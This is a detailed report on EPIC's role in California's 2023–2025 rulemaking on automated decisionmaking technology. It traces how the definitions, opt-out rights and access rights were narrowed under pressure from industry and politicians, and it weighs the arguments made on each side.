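# EPIC and California's Rules on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, 2023–2025

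## The law, the agency and EPIC's part in the rulemaking

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a nonprofit research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that has worked on privacy and free expression since 1994. From 2023 to 2025 it took part in a California rulemaking on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), the state's term for software that processes personal information to make or shape decisions about people. The California Privacy Protection Agency, also now called CalPrivacy, wrote the rules. Its board adopted them on July 24, 2025, against EPIC's advice, and businesses must comply with the ADMT part from January 1, 2027.

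Tenant screening software is an everyday example of ADMT. It turns an applicant's credit history, income and past addresses into a score. If the landlord rejects everyone below a certain score without looking further, the software has in effect made the decision. If a manager reads the file and can overrule the score, the software has only influenced the decision. Much of the fight over the rules concerned the second situation and how much a person has to do before the software no longer counts as ADMT.

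The rules rest on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018, which gives Californians rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them. Proposition 24 amended the act and created the agency. Voters approved the measure on November 3, 2020, and the amendments took effect on January 1, 2023, according to a staff presentation by Anderson and McCulloh (2026), *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights*.

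Proposition 24 left most of the detail on automated decisions to the new agency. One commenter, in the public comments compiled by the CPPA (2025), quoted the two relevant orders. Under the first, the agency must require annual cybersecurity audits and regular risk assessments from businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to consumers. A risk assessment is a business's written analysis of whether the privacy risks of such a use outweigh its benefits. Under the second, the agency must issue rules on consumers' rights of access and opt-out where a business uses ADMT. The agency therefore had to write some ADMT rules, but opponents disputed the extent of its authority throughout.

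### From preliminary comments to a formal proposal

A California agency usually begins a large rulemaking by inviting preliminary comments, before any text exists. It may then circulate discussion drafts, which have no legal force. The formal stage opens with a public notice and a proposed text, on which anyone may comment for at least 45 days. If the agency then revises the text, it must accept comments on the changes for at least 15 more days. After the board votes on the final version, the state's Office of Administrative Law has 30 business days to decide whether the rules may take effect. The office checks new regulations for legal authority and clarity, among other things.

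EPIC joined at the first of these stages, filing comments with two other groups on March 27, 2023, before there was a draft. That October it started a project on risk assessments with money from the Rose Foundation for Communities and the Environment. In *Assessing the Assessments*, Winters (2023) described EPIC's plan to write model assessments, teach consumers what businesses had to examine, and track compliance with the California requirement. Winters argued that assessments work when they are thorough and public, and the project was largely based on the assumption that California would end up with such assessments.

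According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the agency published its first ADMT draft (the December 2023 draft) on November 27, 2023, ahead of the board's December meeting, and a revision on February 23, 2024. The agency formally proposed the rules on November 22, 2024. Comments were first due by January 14, 2025, but the agency extended the deadline to February 19.

EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America filed comments together on that last day, and EPIC's senior counsel Sara Geoghegan testified at the agency's hearing. EPIC (2025) commended the agency for its "strong" proposed regulations when it announced the comments, and recommended six improvements to the ADMT part, including a different definition of ADMT and better access rights.

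That praise is hard to reconcile with what EPIC argued later. The November 2024 draft was already narrower than the December 2023 one. On May 1, 2025, Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, told the board that the rules had become less protective "with each new revision", which must include the revision EPIC had praised ten weeks earlier. The praise was probably tactical. By February, business groups were attacking the proposal as overreach, and EPIC had good reason to defend it if it wanted the agency to resist them.

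### Who pressed for narrower rules in spring 2025

Businesses and their associations accounted for 90 percent of comments on the draft rules before the agency held listening sessions around the state in 2024, according to Ashkan Soltani, its executive director at the time. *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025), a CalMatters story republished by LAist, reported the figure. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members provide about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs according to its *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), filed comments on February 18, 2025.

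A day later, eighteen members of the California Legislature told the board in a letter, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), that neither Proposition 24 nor any other law gave it authority to regulate artificial intelligence. They wanted the ADMT rules scaled back to the specific issue in the statute and asked the agency to redraft the whole package so that it would cost Californians less.

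Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency on April 23, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED obtained the letter and reported in *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side* (2025) that Newsom warned of unintended consequences and substantial costs, and argued that the agency could meet its obligations under Proposition 24 "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". He added that his office had been making these points to agency staff for a year. Tom Kemp, the agency's new executive director, replied that the board and staff were still refining the draft and would take it up again on May 1.

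Agency board member Alastair Mactaggart also had doubts. At the April meeting, he worried that an aggressive rule could prompt industry lawsuits that would overwhelm the small staff with paperwork, KQED reported. There was also concern that technology companies would ask Congress to replace California's protections with weaker federal ones.

In an open letter signed on April 15, EPIC (2025) and 27 other organizations, many of them labor unions, urged the board to continue the rulemaking as voters had directed. They objected to the January removal of Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting of the ADMT rules. They also accused the legislators of wanting the agency to start from scratch. That somewhat overstates the legislators' February letter, which demanded cheaper and narrower rules, though meeting that demand might well have required a complete redraft in practice.

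On May 2, EPIC (2025) attributed the weakening of the draft to "immense pressure" from the technology industry, some lawmakers and the governor. In August, *Californians Deserve Better than Newsom's 'DOGE but Better'* (Geoghegan, 2025) called the rollbacks a result of the industry's push.

The letters show that the board was under pressure, and the order of events is consistent with EPIC's account, but this evidence does not show what persuaded each board member. Newsom's letter cannot have started the retreat if LAist is right that he was endorsing an existing proposal to roll back the rules. The agency said it wanted to simplify the rules and reduce costs to business, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* (2025), a hostile account. Opponents of the rules had been asking for much the same thing. Mactaggart's remarks about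 lawsuits suggest that the board accepted the argument about costs partly because it found the argument sound and partly because it feared the people making it.

### The May revision and the July vote

On May 1, 2025, the board voted unanimously to advance the narrower text (the May 2025 draft). It tightened the definition of ADMT and no longer covered behavioral advertising, which targets people using profiles of their behavior. Board member Brandie Nonnecke voted for the draft but feared that if industry defined what a risk assessment looks like, businesses could end up "writing the exam by which they're graded", LAist reported.

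Williams had asked the board that day for more than the minimum 15 days of comment, and the agency allowed 24, from May 9 to June 2. On June 2, EPIC filed its own comments asking the agency to restore the earlier drafts. It also joined two coalition comments, one led by the UC Berkeley Labor Center and the other by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California (EPIC, 2025).

EPIC was one of some forty organizations that signed the *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment* (2025), a letter posted on EPIC's website. Its tone is very different from that of EPIC's February announcement. The signers told the agency that each version had "conceded more and more" to business, and that the latest draft did the most damage. They were especially bitter about the treatment of workers, who they thought had lost practically all protection under the ADMT provisions.

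EPIC published the report from its Rose Foundation project on June 25. A month later John Davisson, EPIC's director of litigation, told the board that EPIC had planned for the report to build on the agency's risk assessment rules and recommend good practice to businesses. He said that because the agency had weakened those rules, EPIC had to spend a significant portion of the report on their shortcomings instead (Davisson, 2025, *Testimony of John Davisson*). He thanked the staff for years of work, told the board that it was "dropping the ball", and asked it not to adopt the text but to return to the stronger model it had proposed before.

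After receiving about 575 pages of comments from 70 commenters, the staff advised against further changes because the draft "strikes an appropriate balance" between privacy and business needs, the National Law Review reported. Rideshare drivers told the board how opaque software had cut off their accounts, while technology companies complained that the rules were still too broad. The board also had to finalize the package by November, and another round of revision would have used some of the remaining time. The board adopted the rules 5-0.

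Neither camp was pleased. EPIC (2025) complained the same day that the agency had removed key protections after "intense lobbying from Big Tech companies and others". CalChamber (2025) predicted significant harm to the state's economy and said the board had seemingly ignored the requests of Newsom and the legislators. The claim that the board ignored them is hard to reconcile with the May revision, which had given those critics much of what they wanted. CalChamber's complaint makes more sense as an objection to the remaining ADMT rules, which the board had narrowed but not abandoned.

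Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, defended the result two months later in the agency's announcement, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (CPPA, 2025). She said Californians would still have the country's strongest privacy protections, under rules that took account of the "realities of business implementation".

### The rules in December 2026

The Office of Administrative Law approved the package on September 23, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The main duties start at different times:

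- Risk assessments: businesses had to begin complying on January 1, 2026. By April 1, 2028, they must send the agency an attestation that they completed the required assessments, with a summary of the information in them.
- ADMT: businesses that already use it for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing or loans, have until January 1, 2027, to comply.
- Cybersecurity audits: the first certifications fall due between April 2028 and April 2030, with the largest businesses going first.

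The ADMT compliance date had not changed by late November 2026, when Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, described it as the real start of the compliance era for such systems in both Colorado and California. News outlets do not appear to have reported any lawsuit against the California rules by early December.

The agency has already begun to amend parts of the package. CalPrivacy (2026) opened a formal comment period on December 4 for a proposal that deals mainly with opt-out preference signals, the browser settings that tell every website a person visits not to sell or share their data. The sections listed for amendment in CPPA's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for the November board meeting also include five that the 2025 package added, among them those on filing risk assessments, requests to opt out of ADMT and requests for access to information about it. New people will oversee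 some of this work. Only three of the five board members to whom the legislators addressed their February 2025 letter remain, and Smalley (2026) reported in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* that Kemp is leaving in December.

On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. CalChamber led the opposition, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). This bears out the complaint in the April 2025 open letter that many of the groups telling the agency to defer to the legislature were fighting similar rules there.

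The most serious threat to the rules would come from Congress. In April 2026 House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, a national privacy standard that would override state laws. Within days, Kemp wrote to the responsible committee that the bill would cancel existing CCPA rights, as Bloomberg Government reported in *California Privacy Agency Opposes ‘Weaker’ Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). In its *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited California's new rules in arguing for a single federal standard. At a House subcommittee hearing in June, the parties split over whether Congress should displace stronger state protections. By September, one expert whom Quinlan (2026) interviewed for *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* called the chance of any comprehensive privacy law passing that year "vanishingly small".

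## Which automated systems and decisions the rules cover

The ADMT rules apply only when a business uses ADMT to make a significant decision about a consumer. If the software doesn't meet the definition of ADMT, or the decision doesn't meet the definition of a significant decision, the consumer gets no notice, opt-out or explanation under this part of the rules. The agency narrowed both definitions between 2023 and 2025. EPIC described the narrow definition of ADMT as its "chief concern" with the ADMT provisions in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), filed on June 2.

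### From "facilitate" to "replace"

The CCPA does not define ADMT, as IAPP's *CPPA's draft automated decision-making rules unpacked* pointed out, so the agency had to write its own definition. Its initial, broad definition, in CPPA's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (December 2023), covered any system that processes personal information and uses computation to make a decision, execute one or "facilitate human decisionmaking", so it included tools that only helped a person decide. IAPP compared this with the broadest parts of Colorado's privacy regulations, which also cover automated processing with a human involved.

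By July 2024 the agency had added a qualifier that software that only helped a person make a decision had to "substantially facilitate" that decision to be covered. CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) explained the qualifier, and the formal proposal in November kept it. Under CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), the phrase meant that the software's output was "a key factor in a human's decisionmaking". The agency gave the example of a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision.

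The May 2025 draft dropped "facilitate". ADMT now had to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decisionmaking, and a business substantially replaces it when it uses the output "to make a decision without human involvement". According to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the agency made no substantive changes after that. It clarified that profiling (automated evaluation of a person's traits or behavior) counts as ADMT only when it replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking.

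EPIC had wanted a different definition all along, even when it was praising the November 2024 draft. In February 2025, EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) recommended the one in the State Administrative Manual, the rulebook for California's own agencies. The manual defines an "automated decision system" as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that meets three tests:

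- It issues simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation.
- People use that output "to assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking".
- It "materially impacts natural persons".

EPIC liked the word "assist" because businesses mostly use such tools to help a person decide. It also worried that "substantially" would let a business argue that its use was not substantial. The manual's definition is narrower for calculators and databases, though. It excludes them outright, whereas the November 2024 draft excluded them only if they did not function as ADMT.

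In the earlier example, a manager reads an applicant's file and can overrule the tenant score. The table shows when the rules would cover the scoring software, assuming the manager understands the score and the landlord is large enough for the CCPA to apply.

| Version | Operative words | Score is the main factor | Score is a minor factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 draft | "facilitate" | Yes | Yes |
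| November 2024 draft | "substantially facilitate", "key factor" | Yes | Probably not |
| State Administrative Manual | "assist or replace" | Yes | Probably |
| May 2025 draft and adopted rules | "replace", "substantially replace" | No | No |

EPIC used almost this example to show what the May revision would lose. However, the CCPA exempts much of the information in consumer reports that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act already regulates, and many tenant screening reports are consumer reports. The wording of the ADMT definition may never have mattered for those reports. The comparison works best for a score that the landlord or its software supplier builds from other data.

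### What counts as human involvement

A business cannot take its software outside the adopted definition just by having an employee click "approve". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the three conditions that the reviewer has to meet:

- Knowledge: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
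- Analysis: the reviewer must review and analyze the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- Authority: the reviewer must be able to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer fails any one of these, the business is deciding "without human involvement", even though a person took part.

If the manager in the tenant example may not depart from the score, the manager lacks authority and the software is ADMT. A manager who has five seconds per file is a harder case, because the conditions do not mention time. Several commenters asked the agency to require "sufficient authority, resources, and time", but it declined. It explained in *FSOR Appendix B*, the CPPA's responses to comments on the May draft, that the duty to analyze the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". On that reading,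 five seconds would almost certainly be too little to weigh a credit history, an income and a list of past addresses, so this software would be ADMT too. But the explanation is not in the rule, and a business could dispute it by pointing out that the agency refused to put it there.

Other cases are less clear, such as a manager who formally has the authority to overrule the score but knows that the company questions every override. The text requires that authority but does not address pressure against using it.

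What the agency gave up is clearest when a manager has plenty of time, reads everything and could overrule the software's score, but nearly always follows it. The manager meets all three conditions, so the software is not ADMT, however heavily the score weighs in the decision. Under the November 2024 draft, coverage depended on that weight.

### EPIC's argument and the New York precedent

EPIC argued that this test would fail in practice because people over-rely on automated outputs, businesses would classify their own systems as outside the rules, and regulators would have trouble finding the businesses that did so wrongly.

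EPIC's June comments cited Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, to support its point about over-reliance. In three online experiments, participants relied more on an algorithm's advice, relative to advice from other people, as the task got harder. This is fairly weak support for EPIC's point, because people can rely on an algorithm more than on a crowd without relying on it too much. Participants also discounted inaccurate advice more heavily when it was labeled as an algorithm's. And a property manager who sees hundreds of applicants is in a very different position from a volunteer in an online experiment.

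EPIC cited more concrete evidence of how companies influence their reviewers. A 2023 ProPublica investigation described how the insurer Cigna had its doctors reject claims without reading them, and a STAT report described how UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm in cutting off rehabilitation care. The Cigna case fits the agency's test fairly well, since a doctor who does not read a claim has not analyzed the relevant information. The UnitedHealth case is harder for the test to address because it involves pressure on staff who may have had both the time and the formal authority to disagree.

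The premise about self-classification seems stronger. The National Law Review told its business readers that they could use these technologies and avoid "burdensome compliance activities" if there was enough human involvement. That advice is not improper, and some companies may respond by giving reviewers more time and power, which would help applicants. Others will decide that their existing review is good enough, and they do not need anyone's approval to do so.

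EPIC cited as a precedent New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and publish the results. The city's rules cover a tool that "substantially assists" a decision, which EPIC described as meaning that the tool's output is the only factor, the most important factor, or one that overrides conclusions drawn from other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this standard.

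For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required disclosures. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to job applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have concluded that the law did not cover theirs. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, which was EPIC's point about enforcement.

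The New York experience supports EPIC's diagnosis more than it supports the return to the November 2024 draft that EPIC's June comments urged. New York's "most important factor" is close to California's abandoned "primary factor", and employers could evidently avoid that too. If the problem is that businesses judge how much weight their own software carries, a test that requires no weighing, such as "assist or replace", would leave them less room to avoid the rules. Even the manual's definition would leave some room, since a business could dispute whether its tool "materially impacts" anyone.

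CPPA rejected the charge of self-certification, answering that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage" if it is using ADMT, because doing so would violate the CCPA, which the agency can enforce. It called the three conditions a "clear performance-based standard". The agency is right about the law, but EPIC was worried about detection. A landlord that wrongly decides its software is not ADMT will not send applicants an ADMT notice, so the people best placed to complain may never learn that the software scored them.

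### Would a broad definition cover ordinary software?

Several business commenters feared that the definition in the earlier drafts could reach nearly all common business software, including spreadsheets and calculators, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. They also objected to covering technology that merely assists a human decision, which EPIC wanted the rules to cover.

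The complaint about spreadsheets was overstated even in 2024. The November draft excluded tools such as spellcheckers, firewalls, calculators, databases and spreadsheets from ADMT, unless a business used them to do what ADMT does. In one of the draft's examples, a spreadsheet is ADMT because a company uses it to run a regression on its best managers' personal information, look for the same characteristics among junior employees and promote the ones who match. In another, a manager uses a spreadsheet to add up the scores that colleagues gave each employee, and the spreadsheet is not ADMT because it only organizes human judgments.

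Some businesses still thought the definition too broad after the May revision. One commenter argued that a decision based solely on a calculator, "while perhaps not advisable", should be out of scope. Another request was to exempt the search terms that recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates. CPPA refused both, reasoning that if a listed tool replaces human judgment in a significant decision, exempting it would let businesses get around the rules. It responded similarly about AI agents that automate routine business functions, saying that the rules apply if a business uses such agents as ADMT to make a significant decision.

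The objection is stronger against the word "assist". A recruiter's keyword search assists in hiring, and a large employer may use dozens of such tools. Treating each one as ADMT would lead to many notices and opt-out requests, some about software with little influence on who gets the job. But most business software doesn't help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, so the list of significant decisions would have kept it out of the ADMT rules whichever definition the agency chose. EPIC's definition would have added compliance costs mainly in the fields where the consequences for people are greatest.

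### Which decisions are significant

The agency narrowed that list as well. The December 2023 and November 2024 drafts both covered decisions that result in "access to, or the provision or denial of" the following:

- financial or lending services
- housing
- insurance
- education enrollment or opportunities
- criminal justice
- employment or independent contracting opportunities or compensation
- healthcare services
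- essential goods or services, such as groceries, medicine or fuel

In May 2025 the agency removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods or services from the definition, and dropped the words "access to". The adopted definition, as PYMNTS quotes it, covers only decisions that result in "the provision or denial of" the remaining items.

EPIC objected most strongly to the removal of criminal justice from the covered decisions, warning of wrongful arrests and biased predictions. It probably overstated what Californians had lost. The CCPA regulates businesses, and the November 2024 draft listed government entities as an example of nonbusinesses, so the police and the courts would have been outside the rules either way. The draft's one example of a criminal justice decision was the posting of bail bonds, which is a private trade. Removing insurance and essential goods affected far more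 ordinary commerce.

Deleting "access to" matters mainly for prices. EPIC warned that a business could now use ADMT to set prices for rent, insurance or health care that many people could not afford, without owing them any ADMT rights. For example, a landlord's software might estimate what each applicant can pay and quote one of them $3,400 a month for an apartment that it offers to others at $2,600. Under the earlier drafts, that applicant could argue that the price decided whether they had access to the apartment. The adopted text would leave them with the harder argument that an unaffordable offer amounts to a denial of housing.

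EPIC's point about prices needs some qualification. Neither version mentions the prices consumers pay, so the earlier wording would not have guaranteed coverage. Insurance pricing lost a second basis for coverage because insurance is no longer on the list. Software that sets rents from market data without processing anyone's personal information was not ADMT under any draft.

The rules treat algorithmic pay more strictly than algorithmic prices, because "compensation" is still on the list of significant decisions. If software sets a driver's pay from the driver's personal information and no qualified person reviews the result, the company is using ADMT for a significant decision. After one commenter asked CPPA to leave out day-to-day decisions about contract work, the agency confirmed that the rules protect independent contractors in decisions about compensation.

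### The dispute over the agency's authority

Some opponents thought the agency should not have been writing rules this broad. CalChamber (2025) argued that the November 2024 draft exceeded the agency's statutory authority and encroached on work the legislature and the governor were already doing. Newsom and the eighteen legislators made similar complaints.

The most developed version of this argument in the CPPA's compiled comments concerns the phrase "automated decisionmaking". One commenter called it a term of art from European privacy law, where it refers to "a decision based solely on automated processing". The commenter also cited dictionaries, which define "automated" as working without human control. On this reading, the agency could regulate software that decides alone but not software that helps a person decide.

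EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America cited the statute in reply. Its order to write ADMT rules contains the words "including profiling" and requires businesses to give consumers meaningful information about the logic involved. They added that Colorado's AI Act had many of the same requirements, so California would not place a unique burden on companies.

EPIC seems to have the stronger textual argument. California's statute lacks the word "solely", which appears in the European phrase. If the drafters were borrowing from Europe, they left out the word that would have settled the matter in the opponents' favor. The reference to profiling also supports a wider reading, since a business can profile someone and then leave the decision to a person. But the text does not show how far the agency may go. A power to regulate some software that assists people does not obviously extend to all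 such software, and Colorado's choices are little evidence of what California's voters authorized.

CPPA agreed with EPIC about the agency's legal authority but moved toward EPIC's opponents on policy. It told a commenter who wanted only fully automated systems covered that its mandate "is not limited to 'solely' automated decisionmaking". It told critics on the other side that its definition, "both as proposed and revised", was within its authority. By its own account, then, the law did not require the agency to drop "substantially facilitate". It said the revised definition focused on a higher-risk use of ADMT and simplified implementation for businesses "at this time".

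By its own reading of the law, the agency can therefore widen the definition again. IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reported that board member Alastair Mactaggart said "nothing is written in stone" when the board adopted the rules, although he was talking about rules that might prove unworkable, not too weak.

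## The rights to opt out, to get an explanation and to correct

In their March 2023 comments, EPIC and two other groups asked the agency for "robust and effective" disclosure and opt-out rights. They wanted businesses to tell people about an automated system before using it on them, let them opt out easily, and not penalize those who did. The disclosure would plainly describe the system's purpose, factors, logic, data sources and testing. The groups argued that people often don't know that software has made a decision about them, or that the decision went against them.

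A job application shows how much of this survived. Suppose a woman applies to manage a large retailer's warehouse. In a recorded interview she says she has sixteen years of experience, but the retailer's software transcribes "sixteen" as "six". The software scores her 54 out of 100 and automatically rejects her because the cutoff is 60. It counts as ADMT because nobody at the retailer reads her file, and hiring is a significant decision. According to the National Law Review, California's is the only state consumer privacy law that applies to job applicants, so in most states she would have no comparable rights.

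### The notice before the decision

The retailer must give her a pre-use notice before or when it collects the information the software will process. Both the November 2024 draft and the adopted rules require the notice to explain the software's specific purpose, and a generic phrase such as "to improve our services" is not enough. EPIC commended the notice requirement in February 2025, and none of its six requests concerned it.

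The adopted notice must also cover her rights to access and to opt out or appeal, the categories of personal information that affect the software's output, and how the retailer uses that output. It must include a statement that the retailer may not retaliate against her for using these rights, according to *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, a summary by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The notice does not have to include data sources or test results, which EPIC had wanted in 2023.

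In May 2025 the agency cut some of the detail from the notice and let businesses include it in the general notice they already give when they collect data, where applicants may be more likely to skip it. It also let businesses leave out trade secrets, a change Consumer Reports (2025) asked the agency to reverse. But at commenters' suggestion, it added a requirement that the retailer explain how it would make the decision if the applicant opted out, so she can find out beforehand whether a person would read her application.

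### Opting out of the decision

Where a business must offer an opt-out, using it should be fairly easy. The business must provide at least two methods, such as an online form and a phone number, according to the National Law Review, and Bass, Berry & Sims note that the business may not demand extra identifying data. If someone opts out after the processing has begun, the business must stop and pass the instruction on to others who received that person's information through the software. This is close to what EPIC wanted in 2023, but many businesses will not have to offer an opt-out.

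EPIC objected to the exception that lets a business offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out, and wanted the agency to require both. EPIC feared that reviewers would rely too heavily on the software and rubber-stamp its results, and that businesses had an incentive to make approving a result easier than overturning it.

An appeal can be useful because it lets an applicant respond to an actual result and point to a specific mistake. If she opts out at the start, she doesn't know how the software would have scored her, and it might have favored her. But EPIC wanted people to have both options, so this doesn't explain why an appeal should replace the opt-out. The argument for replacement has to rest mainly on cost, because a business offering both would need a manual process for everyone who opts out and a second one for appeals.

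CPPA kept the human appeal exception but tightened it. The person hearing the appeal must now meet almost the same requirements for knowledge, analysis and authority as a human reviewer whose involvement takes software outside the ADMT definition. The agency said this would stop businesses from using the exception where human review is inadequate, while giving them "flexibility" in how they respond to consumers' concerns. The change addresses the crudest forms of rubber-stamping but not reviewers' over-reliance on the software.

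A lender does not have to offer an opt-out if a qualified reviewer either makes the decision, in which case the lender is not using ADMT, or hears appeals. The opt-out right therefore mainly affects businesses that are unwilling to have a qualified reviewer do either. It may do more to encourage human review than to help people avoid decisions made by software.

A separate exception is easier for the retailer to meet. It covers ADMT that a business uses solely to assess whether someone can do a job, and a similar one covers assigning work and setting pay. The November 2024 draft required the use to be necessary for that purpose. The business also had to evaluate the software for accuracy and discrimination, and have policies, procedures and training in place. The adopted rules require only that the software work for the business's purpose and not unlawfully discriminate. CPPA said it dropped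 the necessity test for businesses to make it "easier for them to qualify".

The new wording is stricter in one respect, because a retailer whose software discriminates loses the exception even if it tested the software carefully. But a retailer that never tests may not discover the discrimination, and an applicant cannot discover it either.

EPIC's February comments did not ask the agency to remove the hiring exception, which matters more for job applicants than the human appeal exception EPIC opposed. Even if the agency had abolished the human appeal exception, the retailer could still have refused to let this applicant opt out.

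### Advertising and AI training

The November 2024 draft let people opt out of certain kinds of profiling and the use of their data to train ADMT, as well as significant decisions. A California Privacy Protection Agency fact sheet on an earlier draft listed no exceptions for behavioral advertising or training. The table compares the uses that EPIC addressed.

| Use of personal information | November 2024 draft | EPIC's request | Adopted rules |
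|---|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions | Opt-out, with exceptions | Remove the human appeal exception | Opt-out, with exceptions |
| Behavioral advertising from a company's own data | Opt-out | Keep it | No opt-out |
| Training ADMT for significant decisions, identification or deepfakes | Opt-out | Keep it | No opt-out |
| Training generative models | Generally no opt-out | Add one | No opt-out |

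Advertising can determine whether a person ever sees a job vacancy. EPIC cited a 2017 ProPublica report that companies had targeted Facebook job ads at certain age groups, which excluded older workers.

The CCPA still lets people opt out of "cross-context" behavioral advertising, which draws on their activity across different businesses, websites or apps. This right does not cover ads that a company targets using only what people do on its own service. The November 2024 draft would have closed that gap, which EPIC said benefits Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

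Advertisers and technology companies objected. CCIA, a technology trade association, argued that showing someone an ad is not a decision about that person, and that the rules should stay limited to cross-context advertising. NAI (2025), an advertising trade group, conceded that advertising based on a company's own data may involve ADMT but pointed out that the existing notice and choice rules did not cover such advertising. CalChamber accused the agency of trying to "legislate through rulemaking new opt-out rights".

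CCIA's argument is fairly strong for running-shoe ads but weaker for job ads, because people cannot apply for a vacancy they never see. The statute's reference to profiling also counts against CCIA, since behavioral advertising depends on profiling.

EPIC also answered the industry's warning that a mandatory opt-out would undermine the digital economy. It argued that targeted ads show people lower-quality, more expensive and largely irrelevant products, and that an opt-out would push advertisers toward methods that respect privacy. This does not really address the economic cost, because ads that are bad for consumers can still fund the websites they use. EPIC had a stronger case when it pointed to the gap in the existing opt-out and asked for a choice instead of a ban.

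The CPPA deleted the advertising opt-out and added that a significant decision "does not include advertising to a consumer", which rules out even the argument about job ads. The agency said it wanted to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", a more modest reason than the industry's. In June 2025, Consumer Reports unsuccessfully asked for the opt-out to be restored.

After rejecting the applicant, the retailer might use her interview to train its software. The November 2024 draft would have let her refuse if the resulting system could make significant decisions. EPIC wanted the same right for the training of generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It considered the draft inconsistent because the agency thought training these models was risky enough to require a risk assessment but not an opt-out. EPIC also warned that such models can leak personal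 data, and listed Instagram, LinkedIn, Bing and X's Grok among the services whose owners had begun training before telling users or letting them opt out.

A training opt-out could make a model less accurate for some groups, because the people who use it may not be typical. If older applicants refused more often than younger ones, a hiring model would have less data about older applicants and might judge them less accurately. EPIC did not address this. It asserted that businesses never need to develop ADMT using people's data without their consent, which is an argument for asking permission first rather than offering an opt-out. It did acknowledge that people who opt out cannot be sure a company has removed their data once a model has trained on it.

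CPPA removed the training opt-out, again to simplify implementation and to confine this part of the rules to significant decisions. EPIC had praised the opt-out and tried unsuccessfully to extend it to generative models. At the same time, CPPA removed the opt-outs from profiling workers, students and people in public places. The agency said it might revisit the scope in a later rulemaking.

### What the applicant can learn after the rejection

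Under the November 2024 draft, a business that made an adverse significant decision had to send the person another notice about the right of access. The agency dropped this requirement to reduce the number of notices, reasoning that people would already have the pre-use notice. Consumer Reports wanted the later notice restored. Someone who receives an adverse decision now has to remember a notice that may have come weeks earlier, before they had any reason to care about it.

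If she does ask, and the retailer can verify her identity, it must tell her:

- the specific purpose for which it used the software
- how the software processed her information to generate an output about her
- the outcome, including how the retailer used the output to reach it
- any plans to use the output for further significant decisions

The explanation has to be good enough for her to understand the logic. However, the CPPA said that it "may include" the parameters behind the output and the output itself, so the rule does not plainly entitle her to see her score of 54. Some retailers will probably withhold the score, though they would struggle to explain the decision properly without it.

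EPIC thought that even the score would often be useless without a comparison. The November 2024 draft said that a business "may" provide the range of possible outputs or aggregate statistics, such as the five most common outputs and the percentage of people who received each. EPIC asked the agency to change "may" to "shall" and "or" to "and". It gave the example of a Black apartment applicant who was rejected despite scoring in the 99th percentile for "rentability", and who might then consider a discrimination claim.

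The comparison would help the warehouse applicant too. If most successful managers scored in the 80s, her 54 would look like an ordinary rejection, but a score that low despite sixteen years of experience might make her suspect a mistake. The comparison would be less useful for detecting discrimination in general, because EPIC's wording did not require a breakdown by race, sex or age. A few percentages would reveal little about how to raise a score, though businesses could still object that publishing the range of scores would help applicants game the system.

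The agency left the comparison optional, moving the example to a separate provision on additional information that businesses may choose to give. It said it had cut other parts of the access right to reduce "the amount and granularity" of what businesses must provide.

### Fraud, security and trade secrets

The retailer might also use software to detect invented work histories. It would have a good reason to keep some details secret, because telling every rejected applicant exactly which patterns looked suspicious would show people who fabricate applications what to avoid.

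EPIC accepted that businesses could keep information secret where disclosure would compromise the system, but not simply because the software was used for fraud detection. It wanted any business relying on this exception to explain in reasonable detail why disclosure would do harm. EPIC cited public benefits systems that had wrongly flagged people as fraudulent and cut off their support. The CCPA does not cover such government programs, but EPIC also cited research that found race, gender and disability biases in commercial fraud detection.

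The adopted rules no longer contain a security and fraud exception to the opt-out. Removing it gave consumers little, though it looks like a concession to EPIC. CPPA explained that the exception was meant only for the profiling of workers, students and people in public places, and the agency had just removed those opt-outs. It added that businesses could still rely on human appeals and refuse opt-out requests they believed were fraudulent.

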